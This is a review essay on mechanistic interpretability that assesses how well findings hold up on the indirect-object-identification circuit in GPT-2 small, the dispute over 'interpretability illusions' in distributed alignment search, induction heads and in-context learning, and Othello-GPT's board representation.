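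This means that the 87% figure does not measure how much of the mechanism Wang's team had understood, but the evidence does not show that the team chose the wrong heads.

### Sentences that should defeat the algorithm

Wang and colleagues used their explanation to design passages that should confuse the model. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" between the trip to the store and the gift. Both names then appeared twice, so ruling out repeated names left no answer. The model chose the wrong name 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated John's name instead, the model was wrong only 0.4% of the time, so the added length did not cause the errors.

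The team presented this drop in performance as a success for the explanation, and it does support the idea that the model relies on repetition. But the model still chose the right name about 77% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing between the two names. The three-step algorithm cannot explain this. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", but did not work out the implications.

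Nainani and colleagues later studied such prompt variants and found that the circuit keeps working on sentences where the published algorithm should fail, so its heads can do more than the algorithm describes. In the Pythia copying study, the mechanism stayed the same while the connections varied, but here the list of parts generalises better than the algorithm. The algorithm is best read as a summary of how the heads behave on the original templates.

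Automated searches have so far added little on this point. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares circuits that a fast search method found for different versions of the task. Their faithfulness was poor even on the sentences used to find them: −0.12 and 0.12 for the two possible orders of the names, and −0.52 for passive sentences. Circuits that reproduce the model's behavior so poorly on those sentences cannot show whether its mechanism carries over to new ones.

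### The dispute over an "interpretability illusion"

Later work used the position signal from the S-inhibition heads as a test case for distributed alignment search (DAS). Ordinary patching replaces a component's whole output, whereas DAS learns a single direction, a weighted mix of the numbers in that output, and replaces only the value along that direction. If this changes the model's answer in the intended way, a researcher would naturally conclude that the model stores the information along that direction.

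Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, argued that this conclusion can be an illusion. They illustrate it with a network that simply returns its input $x$. Its three hidden units hold $x$, 0 and $x$, and its output is

$$0\times h_1+2\times h_2+1\times h_3$$

Only the third unit carries the input to the output. The first is disconnected because nothing uses its value. The second is dormant because its value is always 0, although changing it would affect the output.

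Suppose the input is 1 and the experimenter patches in activations from an input of 5. Patching the third unit changes the output to 5, as it should. Patching along the diagonal between the first two units instead changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1, which is also 5. This second patch uses the variation in a disconnected unit to activate a dormant one, but the result makes it look as if the network stores $x$ along that diagonal.

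To look for the same thing in GPT-2 small, the team trained DAS to find the position signal in two places between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. One was the residual stream after layer 8, through which the signal has to pass. The other was the MLP in layer 8, which Wang and colleagues had found to contribute very little. The patches were supposed to make the model choose the wrong name. The team then removed the part of each direction that later components cannot read, and patched again. (For the residual stream, this meant the part that the name movers cannot read.)

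| What the experimenters patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without the unreadable part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without the unreadable part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

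In the MLP, but not in the residual stream, most of the effect depended on a part of the direction that cannot influence the output by itself. The residual-stream direction also closely resembled one that the team had calculated separately, based on what the name movers' attention is most sensitive to. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the residual-stream direction was real and the MLP direction illusory. They recommended using DAS mainly in the residual stream and checking its results in other ways.

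They acknowledged that the MLP might instead contain two representations of position that normally cancel out. They thought this unlikely, partly because they found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the MLP's weights with random numbers. This is their most persuasive result, because random weights cannot contain anything the model has learned.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), the team that had developed DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and called these effects facts about how networks represent information. (This is Zhengxuan Wu, not the Wilson Wu of the permutation study.) They argued that the test can label a direction illusory even when both sides accept it. For example, when they applied it to the third unit of the toy network, removing the unreadable part reduced the patched output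 from 5 to 1.8.

That number depends on a detail of the calculation. Removing part of the direction leaves a shorter vector, and the calculation in the reply uses that shorter vector for patching. Makelov's team restores it to its full length, as their patching formula requires. According to a footnote in the reply, this would make the loss even larger, but the output is then exactly 5, so the third unit passes. The diagonal direction passes too, so this result does not vindicate the test. The toy network has only one output, so only one direction in its hidden layer can affect it, and removing the unreadable part turns every candidate into that direction. The toy example therefore cannot show whether the test works in GPT-2 small, where each MLP has 768 outputs.

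Wu and colleagues also argued more generally that there is no reason to expect a network's activations to avoid directions that later components ignore. A good representation may therefore include a part that later components do not read, so finding such a part is not enough to dismiss the representation.

They were also unimpressed by the MLP result. In their own work on another model they had seen success rates of around 85%, so they considered 4.2% a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that a circuit usually spreads a signal over several components and that three components with an effect of this size would together switch the answer.

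Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and got almost the same results. Patching the residual stream switched 70% of answers, and patching the MLP switched 4%. Both teams agree that the MLP does not normally carry the position signal, but they disagree about what a successful patch there would mean.

In their reply, Wu and colleagues also tested Wang's circuit. They trained DAS on all the heads of layer 8 together and left out one at a time. Leaving out head 6 or head 10, the layer's two S-inhibition heads, did the most harm. But those two heads together switched fewer than 20% of the answers, and neither had any effect alone. The team found a similar pattern among the name movers in layer 9. Wang's team had picked out the most important heads, but the information was spread more widely than their circuit suggests. This fits the gaps that Wang and colleagues found in their own completeness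 test.

### Why a part can have more effect than the whole

In the table above, each learned direction has a larger effect than the whole component that contains it, even in the residual stream, where both sides accept the direction as genuine. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain how this can happen. If an experimenter splits an activation into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. DAS usually trains for the largest possible effect, so it tends to pick a direction that excludes the opposing part.

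Tanyel and Ayvaz tested this by changing only the training goal. When they trained DAS to match the network's own effect instead of rewarding larger effects, most of the excess disappeared. They also found learned directions that had an effect where patching the whole activation had no significant effect, much as in GPT-2 small's MLP.

Makelov's data contain a further hint that this is right. The direction calculated from the name movers' attention, without any training on the model's answers, reduced the logit difference by 111.5%, less than the whole residual stream did. This gives some support both to Wu and colleagues' view that the geometry is ordinary and an unreadable part proves little, and to Makelov and colleagues' view that a successful patch can reflect the search method instead of the network.

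*Parasite Features* (2026) describes a related distinction from recent work. An intervention that creates unnatural activations is harmless if it only disturbs directions the network ignores, and "pernicious" if it sets off processing that would not otherwise occur. The diagonal patch in the toy network is pernicious by that definition, because it switches on a unit that is otherwise never active.

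### Other models and other seeds

Wang's team took a first look at GPT-2 medium and saw signs of more complex behaviour, since some of the heads that directly affected the output did not attend to either name. Merullo and colleagues later reproduced the circuit in that model and found that the model reuses many of the same heads for a different task, naming the colour of an object. Tigges and colleagues tracked the behaviour through the training of several Pythia models and reported that the heads doing a particular job could change while the overall algorithm stayed the same.

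Researchers have done less to check the Pythia results. For the model with 160 million parameters, Tigges and colleagues described 14 heads in seven groups and labelled one of the heads a "previous-token head". After an AI agent questioned that label, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues checked it and found that the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases (*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, 2026).

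He and colleagues ran their exhaustive search on five more models with GPT-2 small's architecture, differing from one another only in random seed. Switching the answer took two heads in these models, compared with three in GPT-2 small. The architecture and the task therefore do not determine even how many heads are needed to switch the answer.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) compares six models from four families: three sizes of GPT-2, LLaMA-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5. Instead of listing heads, it looks for a "core", a small set of directions in the activations that controls the answer. All six models had cores at the two places that matter in Wang's account, the second mention of the subject and the end of the sentence, and manipulating the cores reversed the answer in every model. The models differed in how much they relied on each place. The study measured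 what was left after removing a core, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance:

| Removed core | GPT-2 small | The other five models |
|---|---|---|
| At the second mention of the subject | 0.52 | 0.76–0.88 |
| At the end of the sentence | 0.83 | 0.72–0.97 |

At the smallest core size, removing both cores brought the other five models down to 0.55 or less, whereas removing the first core was enough in GPT-2 small, the most studied of the six. With larger cores, removing one was also enough in some of the other models, so the contrast depends partly on how large a core the researchers allow.

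### How independent the teams were, and how the case scores

Conmy co-wrote the papers on the original circuit, ACDC and copy suppression. Nanda co-wrote the copy-suppression and illusion papers, and Wang's team thanked him for feedback. In the illusion dispute, Atticus Geiger, who led the development of DAS, helped to write parts of Makelov's paper and then co-wrote the reply to it. Makelov and his two co-authors commented on a draft of that reply. The two sides still disagreed, which suggests that their contact did not produce a false consensus. Neither He's team nor Tanyel and Ayvaz's shares an author with the earlier groups.

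Many later papers use the circuit without testing it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026), a study of how models compensate for damage, assumes the published roles of the heads are correct, and *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) uses the circuit to check a new method. Sensible results from such studies give the circuit some indirect support, but the studies would be unlikely to reveal a missing head.

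| Level | Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Components | The S-inhibition heads and name movers are central | Confirmed by several methods on the same weights |
| Components | The 26 heads do most of the work | Refined: other heads and the MLPs also contribute, and the 87% depends on how the test is set up |
| Roles | S-inhibition heads send mainly a position signal to the name movers | Confirmed by both sides of the illusion dispute, but more heads carry it than the circuit lists |
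| Roles | Negative heads lower the right name's score | Confirmed, and refined: they suppress copying in general |
| Roles | Backup heads replace missing name movers | Confirmed, but only partly explained |
| Algorithm | Find the names, rule out the repeated one, output the other | Refined: accurate for the original templates, too narrow for sentences that repeat both names |
| Predictions | Repeating both names should confuse the model | Confirmed in direction, but the model still succeeds more often than the algorithm allows |
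| Predictions | The circuit reproduces the model's preference between the names | Confirmed on average under the original test; contradicted for many single sentences |

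## Induction heads: a mechanism found again, a role disputed

Four of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit are induction heads. Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic had already explained how these heads work in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). In March 2022, largely the same group suggested that induction heads might be responsible for most of what large language models learn from their prompts. Later work has mostly supported the explanation of how the heads work, but whether they are responsible for most learning from prompts is still disputed.

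### How an induction head works

An induction head continues a pattern that has appeared before: after A B … A, it predicts B. Suppose a model splits the name "Dursley" into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When the name comes up a second time and the model has reached "urs", two heads in different layers help it to predict "ley":

1. A previous-token head copies information about each token to the position after it. The position of the first "ley" now carries the information that "urs" came before it.
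2. At the second "urs", the induction head attends to positions that came after an earlier "urs". It finds the first "ley" and raises that token's score.

The rule works for any tokens, even in random sequences that never occurred in training. It needs at least two layers, because the second head uses the first head's output. Elhage and colleagues found these heads in two-layer attention-only models (models without MLPs) but not in one-layer ones, and traced the mechanism in the weights.

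Larger models are too complicated to analyze this way, so *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defined induction heads by their behaviour. When a random sequence is repeated, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token in the first copy, and it must raise that token's output score. Many later studies, including *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (2026), identify induction heads by the attention property alone. They measure the share of a head's attention that goes to that token at each position in the second copy, then average the shares. A head that always gives that token all its attention averages 1.

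This shortcut can mislead. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) examined the ten highest-scoring heads in an ordinary one-billion-parameter model and found that two lowered the right token's score.

### A stricter test of the mechanism

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* introduced a demanding test of explanations. Any explanation implies that some of a network's activity does not matter. The test replaces all of that activity with activity from other inputs and checks whether the network still behaves the same.

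*Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applies causal scrubbing to an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads, on tokens after which induction is especially useful. The model's loss was 0.160 and rose to 0.213 when the researchers gave its two induction heads a different text. They scored each explanation by how much of this 0.053 difference it recovered.

An attention head compares a query from the current position with a key from each earlier position, and copies a value from wherever they match. In the simple account of induction, the query depends only on the current token, the key only on what the previous-token head wrote, and the value only on the token to be copied. Together these assumptions recovered 35% of the difference. The researchers then refined the account in steps:

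| Explanation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Simple account | 35% |
| Other first-layer heads also contribute, in a way that does not depend on where they attend in a particular text | 62% |
| Queries and keys also use the last three tokens | 76% |
| The previous-token head and three others in the first layer run normally | 91% |
| In the query, those three others attend only to the current token; the rest is as in the 76% version | 86% |
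| The previous-token head also has exceptions, such as near quotation marks | 89% |

The 91% version recovers the most but explains less than the two versions below it, because it leaves four heads unchanged and doesn't describe what they do. Tested separately, the assumption about the value recovered 90%, the one about the key 79%, and the one about the query only 51%. The simple account is therefore weakest on what the head searches for. In the Dursley example, the head may look for "D" followed by "urs" instead of "urs" alone.

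The post calls the simple account "quite incorrect". This is fair if the account is supposed to be complete, but the refinements keep both of its steps and add to them. Some of Olsson's co-authors guessed the result roughly correctly when the researchers asked them to, so they evidently had not thought the simple account was complete. The researchers used the same score on the same small model to decide what to add, so the 89% does not independently confirm the refined account.

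### The same mechanism in other models

Olsson's team found induction heads in every multi-layer transformer it studied. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) looked for them in eight small open models. The best head in each scored between 0.869 and 0.978, compared with about 0.011 for a random head.

Removing that one head had less consistent effects. Copying became significantly worse in three of the models, but the effect was weak or not significant in the GPT-2 family. One likely reason is that other heads do the same job. In *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026), five induction heads accounted for only 60.8% of a model's ability to copy. Removing the whole group of closely connected heads they belonged to eliminated nearly all of that ability, even though removing any of the other members individually had almost no effect. Removing the group had similar effects in six models, from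 GPT-2 small to a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. In the larger models, however, the group can include more than half the heads in a layer, which makes the test imprecise.

The most striking rediscovery is in Mamba, an architecture without attention heads. Mamba reads a text one token at a time and updates a running summary, called its state. In *Towards Universality*, Junxuan Wang (not the Wang of the IOI study), Ge and colleagues (2025) traced induction in a small Mamba model with path patching, the technique from the IOI study. They found that a component for mixing neighbouring tokens combines A and B, and the model writes the pair into its state at layer 17. When A appears again, the model uses the state to retrieve B.

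Wang and colleagues conclude that Mamba and transformers implement the same algorithm, although they compared the circuits by inspection and did not measure the similarity. Unlike transformers, Mamba writes the pair into its state one position late, at the token after B. The team could not explain this delay.

Transformers may also have two versions of the mechanism. Olsson and colleagues saw signs in GPT-2 that an earlier head finds the previous copy of the current token and passes on its position, and that the induction head then moves one place forward. This version does not need a previous-token head. But the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small includes previous-token heads that feed its induction heads, so the model may use both versions. As with the copying circuits that vary with word frequency, different components can carry out the same algorithm.

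### Previous-token heads across seeds

If the first step depends on a previous-token head, such heads should appear reliably in newly trained models. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, checked this in four Pythia models with 14 to 410 million parameters, each trained with nine different random seeds. He gave each model English stories at 16 points in training and measured how much each head attended to the immediately preceding token.

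Strong previous-token attention emerged after about 1,000 training steps, or 2 billion tokens, in models of every size. The average correlation between training curves was 0.99 for models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 for models of different sizes. Larger models developed this attention slightly earlier and more steeply, and reached higher peaks.

The location of these heads was less predictable. In the smallest model, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and layer 4 for others, and across model sizes there was little pattern beyond some tendency towards the middle layers. A head's number within its layer is also arbitrary, as Trott notes in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. A claim such as "head 2 in layer 4 attends to the previous token" therefore describes one set of weights, while a claim about when such heads emerge has a good chance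 of holding for another seed.

Trott measured only where the heads attend, not whether later heads use the result. But the timing he found fits the two-step account, since Olsson's team saw induction heads form between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, though in different models.

### The case for a larger role

In-context learning is the ability to use information in a prompt without any change to the weights. The term has two common meanings. One is few-shot learning, in which the model has to continue a pattern from a few examples in the prompt, such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:". Olsson and colleagues chose the other, broader meaning, that a model predicts later tokens in a text better than earlier ones because it has more context. They measured this as the difference in loss between the 50th token and the 500th.

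They offered six lines of evidence that induction heads might account for most in-context learning:

| Evidence | Small models | Large models |
|---|---|---|
| In-context learning improves abruptly when the heads form | Correlational | Correlational |
| A change in architecture that makes the heads easier to form brings the improvement forward | Experimental | Experimental, but weak |
| Removing the heads reduces in-context learning | Causal | Not tested |
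| The same heads perform more abstract tasks | No examples given | A few examples |
| The known mechanism should help with later tokens | Strong, from the weights | Moderate |
| Large models resemble small ones in training | Starting point for the comparison | Analogy |

During the abrupt improvement, the difference in loss rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (the standard unit of loss) and stayed there. One-layer models, which cannot form ordinary induction heads, hardly improved. When the team built the previous-token step into the architecture, even one-layer models improved, and deeper models improved earlier.

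In small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues considered the same experiment only suggestive for small models with MLPs, and they did not run it on their largest models. The main alternative explanation they named is that heads in different layers may learn to work together at this point in training, producing induction heads and other useful mechanisms at the same time.

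The team gave examples from a model with 13 billion parameters to show that induction heads do more than copy text literally. One head attended to the corresponding words in translations between English, French and German. Another matched lines of the same type, such as a month followed by an animal, and gave about 65% of its attention to the right places. The team stressed that these heads also met the strict definition of an induction head. But the translation head scored only 0.20 for copying, compared with 0.89 for a head that copied literally, so it is not a clear example of a head that both copies literally and matches translations.

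### Function-vector heads

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) describes a different mechanism. Certain heads produce a compact signal, called a function vector, that represents the task, such as "give the opposite". Adding the signal to an unrelated prompt can make the model perform the task. These heads attend to the answers in a few-shot prompt, as induction heads would, but some do not show the induction pattern on repeated random tokens.

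In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads and function-vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. To find function-vector heads, they took prompts with shuffled answers and replaced one head's output with its average output on unshuffled prompts for the same task. They scored each head by how much this raised the probability of the right answer. In seven of the models, the top 2% of heads on this score and the top 2% on the induction score shared no heads. But the two scores were correlated, and function-vector heads typically ranked around the 90th to 95th percentile on the induction score.

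Earlier ablation studies had supported a large role for induction heads in few-shot learning. Yin and Steinhardt cite Bansal and colleagues (2023) and Crosbie and Shutova (2024), who found that removing these heads substantially lowered accuracy. In their own first experiment, Yin and Steinhardt also found that removing induction heads did more harm than removing random ones. But when they repeated the experiment with the top function-vector heads left in place, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion parameters did about as little harm as removing random heads. Removing function-vector heads still did serious harm, even when they left the top induction heads in place.

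The earlier result replicates, but the effect comes mainly from heads that score fairly high on both measures. The experiment cannot show which of their two functions matters, because ablating a head removes everything it does. It does show that larger models can still work without the heads that mainly copy.

When Yin and Steinhardt switched to Olsson's loss measure, the result changed. In models with more than 345 million parameters, removing induction heads had a larger effect than removing function-vector heads, though the gap narrowed as models grew. In the smallest models, removing either kind had little more effect than removing random heads.

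The importance of induction heads also depends on architecture. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) compares a standard model with one that gained layers during training and one that runs some layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot learning more than removing induction heads did. But in the two nonstandard models, removing induction heads did more damage to predictions late in a 4,096-token text, and it hurt few-shot learning more than it did in the standard model.

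### Copying tokens and copying meanings

Olsson's hypothesis included "fuzzy" heads that match similar things instead of identical ones. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found such heads in four models with about 7 to 8 billion parameters, but most of these heads were not the ones that copy single tokens.

They looked for heads that copy whole words. If the next word is "waxwing", which the model reads as the tokens "w", "ax" and "wing", a head that copies one token at a time raises the score of "w". A head that carries the whole word should also make "ax" more likely one step later. The team patched one head at a time and measured both effects. Few heads ranked near the top for both. The token-copying heads attended to the next token to be copied, while the whole-word heads, called "concept" heads, attended to the end of the word, where models tend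 to store its meaning.

Feucht and colleagues then removed each kind of head from Llama-2-7b. Without the token heads, the model could no longer copy nonsense but could still translate lists of words. Without the concept heads, it became worse at translation, synonyms and antonyms but still copied nonsense. It could still copy ordinary English words with either kind removed. With 32 token heads removed, it paraphrased a sentence that it should have repeated exactly. The other models gave similar results, except that the effect of removing token heads was less clear in Pythia.

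Concept heads and function-vector heads also do different things. When the team patched concept heads from a Spanish–Italian translation prompt into a Japanese–Chinese one, the model translated the Spanish word into Chinese. In a similar experiment, patching function-vector heads changed the output language but kept the word's meaning.

Whether this supports Olsson's hypothesis depends on what counts as an induction head. If concept heads count, induction does much more than literal copying, as Olsson and colleagues suspected. But their definition requires a head to copy random tokens, and most concept heads do not. A few do, however, and some concept heads in one model had copied tokens earlier in training.

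### Training a model not to copy

Ablations show what a finished model uses, but not what it needed to learn it. Şahin and colleagues trained a one-billion-parameter model while ignoring its errors on every token it could have predicted by induction, about 32% of the training text. Only one of the model's 128 heads reached an induction score above 0.8, compared with 12 in a normally trained model, and the model was 66% less accurate on repeated random sequences. Early in training, a control model for which the same number of tokens were ignored at random copied almost as well as the normal model, so the choice of tokens mattered.

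The team tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks that require producing an answer instead of finding it in the prompt. The model with few induction heads got 19.5% right and the normal model 20.6%. Some tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one often appears among the examples by chance. When the team removed the examples that contained the right answer, the model with few induction heads got 22.1% and the normal model 15.1%, so part of the normal model's success had come from copying.

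Both models acquired this ability at similar times, and function-vector heads still developed in the model that had learned to copy less. This counts against a conjecture by Yin and Steinhardt that induction might help function-vector heads form. They suggested this because many function-vector heads in their models began as induction heads, while the reverse never happened. However, the model that copied less still had some induction, and even a weak form might still have helped. Accuracy was also low on many tasks, and the main comparison used one seed, although two further runs showed similar trends.

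The same experiment reveals a problem with Olsson's measure. The loss difference showed the familiar sudden improvement in the normal model but not in the other. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that induction could not predict, the improvement disappeared and the two models performed about equally well. Olsson's measure mostly tracks copying, so heads that copy would naturally have a large effect on it.

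### How the two claims score

The critics are partly independent of the original group and of one another. Şahin's team, like Yin and Steinhardt, uses the induction score from TransformerLens, a library by Nanda, who co-wrote both Anthropic papers. Feucht's and Şahin's papers come largely from one laboratory, but Yin and Steinhardt work elsewhere and reached their conclusion about few-shot learning at about the same time as Feucht's team.

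For the claim that induction heads exist and work in two steps:

| Level | Finding | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Components | Transformers with more than one layer contain induction heads | Confirmed, and refined: less obvious heads also help with copying |
| Roles | A previous-token head guides the induction head | Refined: other heads and earlier tokens contribute, and GPT-2 may have a second version |
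| Algorithm | Find the last occurrence and copy what came next | Confirmed, including in Mamba |
| Predictions | Removing the heads impairs copying | Confirmed for groups of heads; inconsistent for single heads |

For the claim that they cause most in-context learning, the outcome depends on the measure and the model:

| Measure | Models | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Loss difference between early and late tokens | Small, attention-only | Supported by the proposers' own ablations |
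| Loss difference between early and late tokens | Larger | Open: induction heads often matter more than function-vector heads, but this does not make them responsible for most of the effect |
| Few-shot accuracy | Over a billion parameters | Contradicted for heads that mainly copy tokens; open for heads that score high on both measures |
| Translation and other copying by meaning | About 7 to 8 billion parameters | Refined: mostly the work of separate concept heads |

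## Othello boards and arithmetic: one algorithm or many rules of thumb

The account of induction heads is simple enough to state in one sentence, and researchers mainly dispute how much it explains. For two other behaviours, predicting legal moves in the board game Othello and adding numbers, they dispute whether the network follows a single procedure. Some describe a coherent method, such as tracking the board or adding angles. Others describe many local rules, each only roughly right, that together usually give the right answer. Researchers disagree partly because of the variables they chose to look for.

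### A board the network never saw

Othello players take turns placing discs on an 8×8 board. Each new disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's own colour, and the trapped discs then change colour. One move can affect squares on the far side of the board, so reconstructing a position from a list of moves takes some work.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer, Othello-GPT, only on lists of moves, without giving it the board or the rules. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves (the "synthetic" model) and another on a much smaller set of championship games. The synthetic model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship model. Memorization cannot explain the synthetic model's accuracy, because the error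 rate was still only 0.02% when the team removed from the training data every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

The team then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. A linear probe, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, was wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than its 26.7% error rate on an untrained network. A nonlinear probe with one hidden layer reduced the error to 1.7%, and on an untrained network it did hardly better than the linear probe. Li and colleagues concluded that the network represents the board, and that the representation "appears to be nonlinear in an essential way".

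To find out whether the network uses this information, they adjusted its activations until the nonlinear probe decoded a board with one disc flipped. They then compared the model's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting both missing moves and illegal ones. The model averaged 0.12 errors per position, against 2.68 without the adjustment. The adjustment worked even for boards that no legal game could produce, with 0.06 errors against 2.59.

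### Black and white, or mine and yours

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, studied the weights of Li's synthetic model. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player whose turn it was ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"), rather than by whether it was black or white. Of the three, only Nanda also worked on the clock account of modular addition.

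| Probe | Labels | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white, empty | 75.0% |
| Nonlinear | Black, white, empty | 98.7% |
| Linear | Mine, yours, empty | 99.6% |

A little algebra shows why the labels matter so much. Let $m$ be 1 for a disc that is mine and −1 for one that is yours, and let $t$ be 1 if black is to move and −1 if white is. The colour of the disc, with 1 for black and −1 for white, is then

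$$\text{colour}=m\times t$$

If the network stores $m$ and $t$ along separate directions, a linear probe can read either of them but cannot multiply them. Black corresponds to $(m, t)$ values of (1, 1) and (−1, −1), white corresponds to (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and no straight line separates the two pairs. A probe with a hidden layer can do the multiplication.

This also explains how inaccurate the linear probe was. On average over a game, just over half the squares hold a disc. A probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 73% of the time, close to the 75% that Nanda and colleagues measured.

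*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a standard worry about Li's experiment, that the nonlinear probe itself might have computed the board. The probe probably computed only the last step, from "mine" and "yours" to black and white. The rest was already in the network, where a linear probe could read it.

Nanda and colleagues also used a simpler intervention, adding the "mine", "yours" or "empty" direction to the residual stream with no step-by-step adjustment. Flipping a disc this way left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 0.12 for Li's method and 2.72 for no intervention. Erasing a disc left 0.02, compared with 0.11 and 2.73. Some attention heads also attend only to every second move, and so to one player's moves at a time, which supports the "mine" and "yours" account without relying on a probe for colour.

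The representation looked complicated only in the variables the analysts had chosen, as in Nguyen's work on modular multiplication. Nanda and colleagues write that their results do not contradict Li's. This is true of the measurements and of the claim that the network represents the board, but Li's team had also wrongly ruled out a simple linear form for that representation.

The two teams overlapped, since Martin Wattenberg co-wrote both papers. According to Nanda, Wattenberg had expected the representation itself to be nonlinear, while Chris Olah had predicted that it was linear and that the probe was doing extra computation on top of it. Two researchers in this field rarely commit to opposite answers before an experiment.

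Later tests support the new coding. Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, recreated the linear probes and reported near-perfect edits. *From States to Dynamics* (2026) measured 99.4% to 99.5% accuracy in the later layers, using a public port of the model and 1,000 new games. Separate probes for 64 squares may still not be the most natural description. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) points out that squares and colours are distinct concepts, and looks for structure that the separate directions share.

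### The features a sparse autoencoder missed

A probe finds only the features its designer specifies. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained without anyone specifying features, so checking whether it recovers the known board directions is a good test of whether it finds what matters. In early 2024, an independent researcher ran this test on a newly trained Othello model.

The researcher looked for 192 features, one for each of the three possible states of each square. A feature passed if, at least 90% of the time, it was more active on a random board where the state held than on one where it did not. Linear probes passed for 180 of the 192, failing only on the four central squares. Only nine of the SAE's 1,024 features passed, and all nine detected empty squares. Changing the SAE's design and the layer it read raised the number to 33.

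The new model was much weaker than Li's, and its top prediction was an illegal move 5% of the time, which might have explained the result. But a group on a training programme led by Nanda had already trained SAEs of several sizes on Li's original weights. When the group saw the nine-feature result, they replied that their own results were extremely similar. Agreement in this field is rarely more independent than this, because neither side knew the other's answer and they studied different weights. However, the group gave no detailed figures and decided a full write-up was no longer necessary.

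The two efforts shared a method, so their agreement may reflect SAEs more than the network. Interventions had already shown that the board directions control the model's moves. But an SAE is trained to keep few features active at once, and a square-by-square description always needs 64 active features. One of the features found instead responded to several squares at once. It was highly active when F2 to F6, five squares in a line, all held white discs.

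*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It compares SAEs with linear probes on an Othello model and finds that the SAEs' features are more robust and better separated, whereas the probes mainly detect whatever helps with classification. The two conclusions conflict less than they seem to, because an SAE can find many meaningful patterns and still miss the variables a person would have listed.

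### Local rules

The network represents the board, but that does not explain how it computes the board from the moves, or the legal moves from the board. In 2024, another group on Nanda's programme studied both steps and concluded that Othello-GPT probably relies on a "bag of heuristics".

One of the rules they traced is roughly that if a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are not empty, the network shifts its estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This is often right, because a disc at A4 tends to capture its neighbours, but the rule also applies when it should not, and later layers have to correct the mistake. Across many games, the group saw the network's estimate for a square move back and forth from layer to layer, as we would expect if the network were adding up many unreliable rules.

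The evidence is more systematic for legal moves. Othello has 1,036 line patterns that make some move legal. The group found 610 neurons that each detected one or more patterns for a single move almost perfectly, with an F1 score (which combines missed detections and false alarms) above 0.99. Such neurons in three of the later layers covered 75.2% of the patterns, and lowering the F1 cutoff to 0.9 raised this to 90.6%. Ablating pattern neurons in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of the corresponding move by 1.5% on average and hardly changed the others. In the last layer, the same experiment raised the probability by 15%, so those neurons normally make their moves less likely, perhaps because the model had to learn to treat all legal moves as equally likely.

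This challenges the earlier account less than the phrase "bag of heuristics" suggests. The pattern neurons take the state of the board as their input, so they depend on something like the representation that Li and Nanda found. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) combines the two ideas. It looks for neurons that follow simple rules in a network that first updates its representation of the board and then uses it to determine which moves are legal.

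Nanda and colleagues did not claim that the board explained everything. They found that from about move 30, the network increasingly often gets the legal moves right in an earlier layer than it gets the whole board right. It may be able to use shortcuts when few squares are empty. Editing the board still changed the predictions late in the game, leaving an average of 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without the edit, so the network seems to use both the board and shortcuts.

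### When a list of rules is an algorithm

It is hard to say what a "real" algorithm would look like in this network. A person would replay the game, updating the board after each move. That takes up to 60 sequential steps, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers, and it has to check all the squares in parallel. A short program rewritten to run in parallel would become many local checks, and someone who examined them one by one might not realize that they form a program.

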